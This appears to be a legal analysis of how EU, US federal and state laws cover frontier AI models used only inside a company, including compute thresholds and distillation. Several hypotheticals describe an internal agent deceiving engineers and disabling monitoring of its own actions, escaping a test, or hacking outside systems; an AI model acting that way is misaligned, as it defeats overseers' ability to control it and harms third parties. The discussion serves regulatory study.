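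Whether a frontier laboratory's system is exempt depends largely on the word "exclusively". If the example laboratory built a planning tool solely for the French defence ministry, the tool would be exempt. The company would still have duties for the general-purpose model inside the tool if it also sold that model to businesses. Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, so even a general-purpose model made solely for the ministry might not be exempt, although the same article preserves member states' powers over national security. An internal coding agent is not exempt merely because a government considers the company strategically important.

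### The reporting duty for large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained the only federal duty that applied to training itself. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about what industry can supply.

The order instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them.

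A developer had to describe its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the weights and the training process. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The duty could therefore begin before training did, and it applied whether or not the model was released or used.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to make these reports routine. Every quarter, companies would have had to declare any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal covered companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, so a company could not have avoided reporting by moving a run to its Paris branch. BIS never issued a final version.

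The legal basis for the reporting duty was open to challenge. The Defense Production Act allows surveys of industry, and BIS argued that the government needed to know whether companies could supply safe and reliable models for defence. But permanent reporting on the safety of commercial products goes well beyond a survey of defence supply. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and no court appears to have settled the question before then. Congress had never enacted the duty, so another executive order was enough to end it.

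The example laboratory's model used twice the threshold amount of computing power. Under the order, the company would have had to tell Commerce about the planned run, its security measures and its red-team results. If the successor was also going to exceed the threshold, the company would have had to report that project while its engineers were still using the first model to write the code. But the order did not specifically require the company to report how much of the work a model was doing, and it did not require the company to obtain permission. The public would probably have learned nothing, because the Act generally keeps such information confidential.

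### Voluntary testing

The government now tests unreleased models only if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

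NSM-25 had gone a little further by directing NIST's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover, among other abilities, a model's ability to automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities, which is close to what the example laboratory is doing. NSPM-11 has no equivalent list of abilities to test.

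The federal testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the current scheme. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose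 those partners together. Under section 3(c), these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The Trump administration has been secretive about its voluntary AI testing framework. CBS News reported in August that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

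Keeping the exact cyber tests secret is easier to justify than keeping the whole framework secret, because published tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. It also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners.

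The Congressional Research Service says gaps could open if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Two more gaps appear when a model is deployed internally. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that plans no release has no date to count from. And because the threshold measures cyber capability, a model that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at hacking might never meet it. The example laboratory could still volunteer its model for assessment, but the order does not penalise it for declining.

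### An export order that covered employees

Ten days after signing the order on voluntary testing, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction on two Anthropic models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Fable or Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours because it could not reliably separate its users by nationality.

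Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model and approved its deployment. If that account is right, taking part in voluntary testing did not protect the company.

The dispute was about whether users could bypass the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a serious way to bypass them and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow workaround that had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

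The legal grounds for the letter were a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the two provisions unprecedented. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing power did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

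Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export control. A control on weights would hardly affect ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. It would mainly affect the company's own foreign researchers, because US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States as an export. He warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model.

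On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

This federal power has come closest to regulating internal deployment, because access by an employee can be enough to trigger it. A similar letter to the example laboratory could stop its Paris engineers, and any foreign staff in San Francisco, from using the model until the company obtained a licence. But the company has no duty to obtain one until it receives a letter, and officials have to know enough about an unreleased model to write that letter. Even then, American staff in San Francisco could continue the same automated research.

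### General laws and the FTC

Some federal laws apply to a laboratory regardless of how AI is defined. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on hacking and fraud. The main hacking statute punishes intentional access without authorisation, so it fits a criminal who directs an AI agent at a bank much better than a laboratory whose agent escapes from a test without the laboratory intending it.

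The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. This power covers most businesses but largely excludes non-profits. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's article for Axios, cites one person familiar with the inquiry as the source for what the FTC's demands contain. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The same person expected the FTC to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue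 AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively".

An investigative demand can cover more than the conduct the underlying law prohibits. The FTC can request documents without first proving a violation, although it needs a court order to compel a company that refuses. It could therefore obtain records about a model that no customer has used, if they are relevant to a possible violation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the subpoenas came amid growing public concern about frontier models. The subpoenas are not findings that either company broke the law.

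To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. If the example laboratory falsely advertised that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it, customers of its other products might have relied on that claim. If the laboratory had said nothing about internal models, the FTC would usually have no statement to challenge, though leaving out a fact can be deceptive when it makes another statement misleading.

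A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Running an internal agent that broke into a hospital's computers and exposed patients' records might meet this test. Having an agent write code for its successor for six months almost certainly would not, if it caused no injury and no particular injury was expected. The risk that the successor might one day be dangerous is too remote for a standard that Congress wrote to protect consumers.

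The FTC also generally cannot impose a civil penalty under this power for a first violation. Instead, it seeks an order governing the company's future conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. The FTC has a stronger case when a company has made specific public promises about safety, so state laws that require laboratories to publish their safety plans may give it more statements to enforce.

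## Do US state laws reach models used only inside a company?

State laws reach models used only inside a company if the company is a large frontier developer. California, New York and Illinois all require these companies to manage the risks of using their models internally and to send summaries of those risks to a state agency. But the public learns about a particular model only when the company releases it, and the company largely decides what counts as serious internal use. California's law covers the example laboratory throughout its six months of internal use. New York's covers the model only if some of the work happens in New York, and it is less clear whether Illinois's applies.

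### Separate duties for release and internal use

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company deploys a frontier model only when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. New York and Illinois adopted the same wording. Employees are not third parties to their own employer, so a company that gives a model only to its staff has not deployed it.

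A developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model outside the company. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Other clauses deal with internal use. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its frontier models, whether or not it has released them. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".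 The company must follow its framework, and in California a large developer that doesn't faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires official permission for internal use. A company that finds a serious risk can continue if its framework allows it.

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

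Automated AI research is not on that list, although the EU's Code of Practice counts the ability to do it among the sources of systemic risk. The definition could still cover some of the example laboratory's work, because the model the company uses does not have to be the model involved in the incident. If the coding model could foreseeably leave a flaw that let its successor escape control, that risk would come from internal use of the coding model. A general worry that faster research will lead to dangerous models is probably too vague to count as "foreseeable and material".

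Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services, New York's to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's to the state's emergency management agency. Read literally, "any" means a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The framework largely closes this loophole because it must describe how the company assesses internal risks, but the company decides how often to assess them.

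The states intended to exempt these summaries from public-records requests, but New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, contains a drafting error. Its confidentiality clause refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably correct the reference, because legislators modelled the act on California's law, which plainly keeps the summaries confidential.

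Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents, including those that happen during internal use. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Most incidents the laws list involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit such behaviour does not count. An internal agent that switched off the logging of its own actions and hid this from engineers might qualify. An agent that broke into another company's computers probably would not, if it did not deceive its developer and the damage fell short of catastrophe.

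California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers or violations, if those employees are responsible for handling the risk of such incidents. California's protections are broader than the rest of its law because they cover any foundation model. A safety specialist at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from an internal model too small to be a frontier model. An engineer who only uses the coding agent is not a "covered employee", but can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law to report violations.

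### Testers, contractors and partners

Without the exclusion for third parties who mainly develop or evaluate a model, a company would have to publish a report when it gave the model to outside testers, even though that report is supposed to summarise their tests.

The exclusion applies only if the third party is developing or evaluating the same model that it receives. Suppose the example laboratory hired a contractor to use the existing model to write code for its successor. The contractor would be using one model to develop another, so on a literal reading the laboratory would have deployed the existing model and would have to publish a report. It would not have to publish one if its own engineers did the same work. Illinois adds "researching" to the exclusion, but that too must be research on the model received. It covers academics who study how the model reasons, but not chemists who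 use the model to study molecules.

Large previews are harder to classify. A company might give 10,000 customers early access and call it an evaluation, while the customers use the model for their ordinary work. Evaluation would hardly be the customers' primary purpose, but none of the laws specifies whose purpose counts.

The laws do not define "third party" either. They define "affiliate" as a company under common control, but use the term only to add up revenue. If the example laboratory's Paris office were a separate French subsidiary, giving it the model might therefore count as deployment. That would be odd, because the staff and their work would be the same.

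### Who decides what "extensively" means

None of the three laws defines extensive internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that it could depend on how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. They overstate the importance of extensive use when they call it the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The word "extensively" appears only once in each law, in the clause on reviewing risks before a decision. The duties to manage internal risks, send summaries and report incidents apply to internal use of any extent.

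"Internal use" has no definition either. In a sense, staff who test a model for dangerous abilities are using it, and so is a training program that feeds the model's answers to another model.

The company writes the framework, so it is the first to decide what counts as extensive use. It could define extensive use as access by more than 1,000 employees. Work by a team of 40 researchers running thousands of copies of a model would then never reach the review stage. The attorney general could argue that such a framework does not comply with the law, but only after officials found out about the work. A court would probably start from the ordinary meaning of "extensive", which covers six months of daily engineering work.

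Companies have similar discretion in deciding whether they have "substantially modified" a model, though they must explain in their frameworks how they decide. A company must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version, but not when it modifies an internal copy. If it releases a model and then trains its own copy further, the public report may describe a less capable model than the one its staff use.

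Changes to the framework raise the same problem. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's law does not define the term.

New York's officials have the most power to settle these questions. The state's new office can make rules to implement the act, so it could define "extensively". A company also needs the office's agreement to replace the quarterly summaries with a different schedule. In California, the company can choose "another reasonable schedule" and only has to inform the state. Illinois's law is ambiguous about whether the emergency management agency must agree to the schedule or only to later updates to it.

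California's Department of Technology must give advice each year on the law's definitions, first by January 2027. That advice covers only the terms that determine which models and companies are large enough for the law to apply, not "deploy" or "extensively".

### How Kwon and Casper compare the rules

Kwon and Casper read four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They looked for ways an internal system could escape oversight and found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

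| Rules | Unclear scope | Changing systems | Regulators' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Own use suggests coverage, with a narrow exception for science | The provider judges which changes are material | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed reports when a model reaches the market |
| California | Covers internal use, but "extensively" is undefined | Quarterly summaries and a yearly review of the framework | Summaries without the underlying data; incident reports; whistleblower protection; no registration |
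| New York | As in California, but limited to models with a link to the state | As in California | Summaries and incident reports; registration; no whistleblower protection |
| Federal bill | Enforcement depends on release outside the company | Yearly updates to Congress; deployment treated as a single event | Officials can demand code, data and weights, but must know which company to ask |

The federal bill shows how a law can cover a company and still have little effect on its internal models. It would require developers of advanced systems for interstate or foreign commerce to hand over materials on request. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a system without complying could not apply to a system kept inside the company. Kwon and Casper also find a circular problem. Officials can demand information about a company's training runs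 and internal systems only if the law covers the company, but they need that information to establish that it does.

In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to matter. Several teams may also adapt the same model, so one assessed system becomes many. The EU's Code handles this better than the state laws, because new tools or more computing power at the time of use can require the provider to reassess the risks. But the provider still decides whether the change has undermined its earlier assessment.

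Kwon and Casper compare legal texts, which can show that a company could avoid a duty but not that any company has done so. The comparison also cannot establish how heavily laboratories use unreleased models or how officials will interpret "extensively". Some of these answers might be in the confidential summaries, but outsiders cannot read them. Kwon and Casper are suitably cautious in most places, writing that the gaps "may" let internal systems escape oversight. However, they treat California's quarterly schedule as fixed, although the company can change it. They also found no independent check on what companies report under the state laws, but they wrote before Illinois required audits.

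### Registration and New York's borders

New York's registration duty partly addresses the circular problem. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The duty can therefore begin during training, long before release. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. New York publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

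The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Kwon and Casper object that this identifies developers but not the systems they run internally. But the act also requires the statement to include any information the state's office requests, so the office could probably ask for a list of internal frontier models without new legislation.

The more serious limit is territorial, since the act covers the example laboratory's internal model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York State. Even one engineer improving the model from Brooklyn might bring it within the act, because the model would then be "developed" partly in the state. Running it on a server in Buffalo would probably count as operating it there. The act does not address remote staff or rented servers.

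Because this clause applies to models, not companies, registering one model does not bring the company's other models into scope. Suppose the laboratory's chat service used a different frontier model and had customers in New York. The company would have to register and publish a framework for the chat model, but it could leave the coding model out of both the framework and the summaries.

California has no such clause, and Illinois has one only in its registration rules. Illinois's duties on frameworks and summaries apply to a large developer's "frontier models" without mentioning where the models are. American courts generally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct entirely outside it, so a company with no connection to Illinois would have a good defence. If the company sold one frontier model there, it could still dispute whether the law covers a second model that it uses only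 in California, but the wording suggests that it does.

Lawyers tend to describe the reach of these laws by referring to released products. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* treats a developer as subject to the law of any of the three states where users can access its models. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the laws as a de facto national standard because developers will deploy and operate their systems in all three states. Both are right about popular chatbots, but a company can choose the state where it keeps an internal model.

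### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this requirement goes significantly further than the laws of the other two states.

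The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. That section also requires the company to follow its framework, so the auditor can check whether the company reviewed a model's risks before using it extensively. Incident reports, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them.

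Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, auditors must have access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require them to read these on its premises without taking notes. The law does not expressly give auditors access to the model. But they could argue that they need logs of internal use for their work, and a company would struggle to prove that it had followed its framework without showing them some records.

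The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The public could learn from these that a company had broken its rules on internal use, even without learning which model was involved.

The audit tests compliance, not safety. If a framework defines extensive use very narrowly, the auditor can criticise the definition, but a company that follows it may still pass. The law also has a small gap for models a company never releases. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", a period with no clear starting point if it has deployed no model.

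A company may eventually be able to comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one, if Illinois officials accept the federal law as equivalent. The federal law would have to require comparable independent audits, but the current federal testing scheme is voluntary.

### The example laboratory, month by month

For the table, we assume that the laboratory's staff start using the model in January 2027 and that the company releases it in all three states in July. We also assume that the company runs the model partly in New York and Illinois, to show what their laws would require. If the six months of internal use had fallen in the second half of 2026, only California's law would have applied. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

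| Date | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2027 | Publish the framework; review risks before extensive internal use | Prepare to register | Prepare to register |
| January | Follow the framework | Have a disclosure statement on file; publish the framework and follow it | Have a disclosure statement on file; inform safety staff of their whistleblower rights |
| February | No regular filing | No regular filing | No regular filing |
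| March | Send a summary of any internal-use assessment | Send a summary | Send a summary |
| April and May | No regular filing | No regular filing | No regular filing |
| June | Send a second summary | Send a second summary | Send a second summary |
| July, on release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
| January 2028 | Continue summaries and yearly framework reviews | Continue summaries and yearly framework reviews | Publish the framework; yearly audits begin |

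The summary dates assume the company keeps to a three-month schedule starting in January. Incident reports may be due in any month. If the coding agent deceived its engineers and disabled their monitoring in February, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. It would not have to announce the incident publicly.

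If the company did no work in New York or Illinois, it would have no New York duties until July, and it would be doubtful whether it had any Illinois duties before release. It would still owe California its summaries for the whole period. It could probably avoid the EU's duties by keeping its Paris engineers from using the model, but its California duties would not change.

The Illinois requirements for transparency reports, summaries and incident notices seem to start when the act takes effect in January 2027, because the enacted text gives a later start date only to the framework and the audit. Wilson Sonsini also describes most provisions as starting then. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* dates the transparency reports to 2028, but it was written before the governor signed the bill.

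In 2027, Illinois will require summaries of any assessments of internal risks, but it won't require a framework that provides for such assessments until a year later. The example laboratory will already be making these assessments for California. A company that California doesn't require to make them could skip them and truthfully tell Illinois that it had nothing to summarise.

Over the six months, California would receive the company's own account of the risks at least twice. The public would have the general framework but might not know that the coding model existed. None of the laws specifically requires the company to disclose how much of the successor's code the model was writing.

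### Laws aimed at uses in Colorado and Texas

Other states regulate what people do with AI, regardless of how powerful the model is. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the best-known example, imposed duties on developers and users of systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Much like Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, it exempted research, testing and development before a system's release or first use, except under real-world conditions.

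The exemption never had any practical effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Colorado first planned to apply the act from February 2026, then moved the date to 30 June. It also describes a federal lawsuit and strong criticism from industry. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 act will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law, SB 26-189, should apply from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must make rules before that date. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such technology.

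Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* explains that the new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer. For a frontier laboratory, this scope matters more than any research exemption. The example laboratory's model writes software and makes no such decisions, so it would fall outside the law even after release. If the company used it to choose between job applicants in Denver, the law would probably apply even if no customer had ever seen the model.

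Texas also regulates uses of AI rather than the power of models, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* observes. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain aims, including encouraging suicide or crime and unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Because the act covers development, a company can violate it before anyone uses its system.

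Enforcement is weaker at that stage because the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty for a system "that has not been deployed", though they can apparently still ask a court to stop the violation. Unlike the frontier laws, the Texas act does not define deployment as supply to a third party. It describes a deployer as someone who deploys a system "for use in this state", which could include a company using its own system in an Austin office. But the attorney general's special power to demand information under the act depends on a consumer complaint, and consumers are unlikely to complain about a system they do not know exists.

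The act also changes Texas's older law on biometric data, which generally requires consent before a company captures someone's voiceprint or face geometry for a commercial purpose. It exempts processing such data to develop, train or evaluate AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A laboratory could rely on this exemption to train a speech model, but it could face penalties under the older law if it later used the same data for a commercial purpose that the exemption does not cover.

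Texas has no general exemption for research. An earlier version of the bill lifted most duties for systems that participants in a state testing programme used only for research, training or other work before deployment. The enacted law drops that clause but keeps the programme, whose purposes include research and other pre-deployment work. A company needs official approval to join, and the core prohibitions still apply to participants. The example laboratory would gain little from joining, because the Texas act does not restrict using a model to write code for its successor.

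## Which models and developers are left out by size or type?

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable it is. A laboratory that trains a larger model is exempt from most of the duties in those laws if it earned $500 million or less in the previous year. The EU's thresholds are lower and more flexible. The example laboratory used 2×10^26 operations and earned $600 million, so it is above every threshold, but fairly small changes to its training or sales would put it below some of them.

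| Threshold | Where | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | EU | The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as general-purpose |
| 10^25 operations | EU | The AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| 10^26 operations | The three states | The model is a frontier model, and its developer must report serious incidents and publish a report on release |
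| $500 million in revenue | The three states | The developer is "large" and must also publish a safety framework and report on internal use |

The 10^23 figure, from the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, is only indicative. A model above it that can do only a narrow range of tasks is not general-purpose, while one below it with an unusually wide range can be. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, but a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The state thresholds leave no room to argue that a model above them should be exempt or that one below them should be covered.

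### Calculating training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

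Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Training uses 6 × (3×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 9×10^25 operations, which is nine times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but 10% below the state threshold. If the laboratory then uses another 2×10^25 operations for post-training, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under state law.

| Model | Operations | General-purpose in the EU | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Frontier model in the states |
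|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9×10^22 | Probably not | No | No |
| 30 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 3.6×10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 300 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 9×10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model after 2×10^25 operations of post-training | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a laboratory counts as a frontier developer also depends on its plans. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A laboratory that plans the post-training from the outset is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining. If it decides on the extra training later, its duties also start later, and an outsider would struggle to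 tell when it decided.

The state laws do not specify a calculation method. The formula is approximate, and in this example an underestimate of about 10% would be enough to make a model over the threshold appear to be below it.

### What counts as training

In all three states, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages. Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. The state laws don't mention synthetic data.

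Computation for reinforcement learning is hard to count because the model makes many attempts at a task, and developers may discard most of them before adjusting its weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the laboratory keeps one attempt in four, it uses eight operations per parameter on generation for every six on learning. Of the 2×10^25 operations of post-training in the example, only about 0.86×10^25 would be learning. If only those counted, the model's total would be just under 9.9×10^25, below the state threshold. The most natural reading of the state laws includes the discarded attempts, since generating them is part of reinforcement learning, but no clause settles the question.

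The rules also differ when one company trains a model and another modifies it. The Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, the threshold is 3×10^25, so a company that downloaded the model and modified it using 2×10^25 operations would not become the modified model's provider in the EU.

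The same company would also fall outside the California and New York laws, for a different reason. The extra training brings the model's total to 1.1×10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The original developer used 9×10^25 and the modifier 2×10^25, so neither qualifies, and no one has to produce a transparency report for the model.

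This is probably a drafting gap. The legislators evidently wanted to exempt businesses that adapt other companies' models, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law does not cover companies that only build applications on them. But the same wording exempts a company that does a fifth of a frontier model's training. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Because those specifications include the original training run, Illinois could arguably count the original developer's computing power toward the total for a company that later trains the model further.

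Two companies could also deliberately split a training run between them. In New York and Illinois, the definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover two sister companies that each do half of the run. California's list of definitions does not include "person", and its rule on affiliates adds up their revenue but not their computing power. A court might still treat the sister companies as one developer if they had split the work only to avoid the law.

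### Small models trained by large ones

Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to help train a smaller one, the student. The student may be trained on text the teacher generated, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. It can acquire much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. This makes training compute a weaker measure of capability, because most of the computing power behind the student's abilities was used to train the teacher.

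Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6×10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a twentieth of the state threshold. In the EU, the student would still be a general-purpose model, so its provider would have the basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content. In the three states, no duties would apply to the student.

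The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which makes some difference here. A teacher with 300 billion active parameters uses about 6×10^11 operations to generate one token. Generating two trillion of the student's training tokens would add 1.2×10^24 operations and bring the student's total to 4.8×10^24, still below the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher generated all 20 trillion, the total would be about 1.6×10^25 and the Act would presume systemic risk. The total crosses the threshold once the teacher has generated a little more than half of the student's training data. However, the 9×10^25 operations used to train the teacher do not seem to count towards the student's total under the recital's wording.

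DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, showed in January 2025 how effective distillation can be. It fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger model R1. The resulting student model solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher, it solved 47%. Results from one competition are weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but they show that two models of the same size can differ greatly because one learned from a teacher whose own training is not counted in the student's training total.

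R1 itself would have been below the state threshold. By DeepSeek's published figures, the model on which it built R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed R1 among its examples of modern frontier models. Legislators relied on this analysis while voting on a definition that excluded R1.

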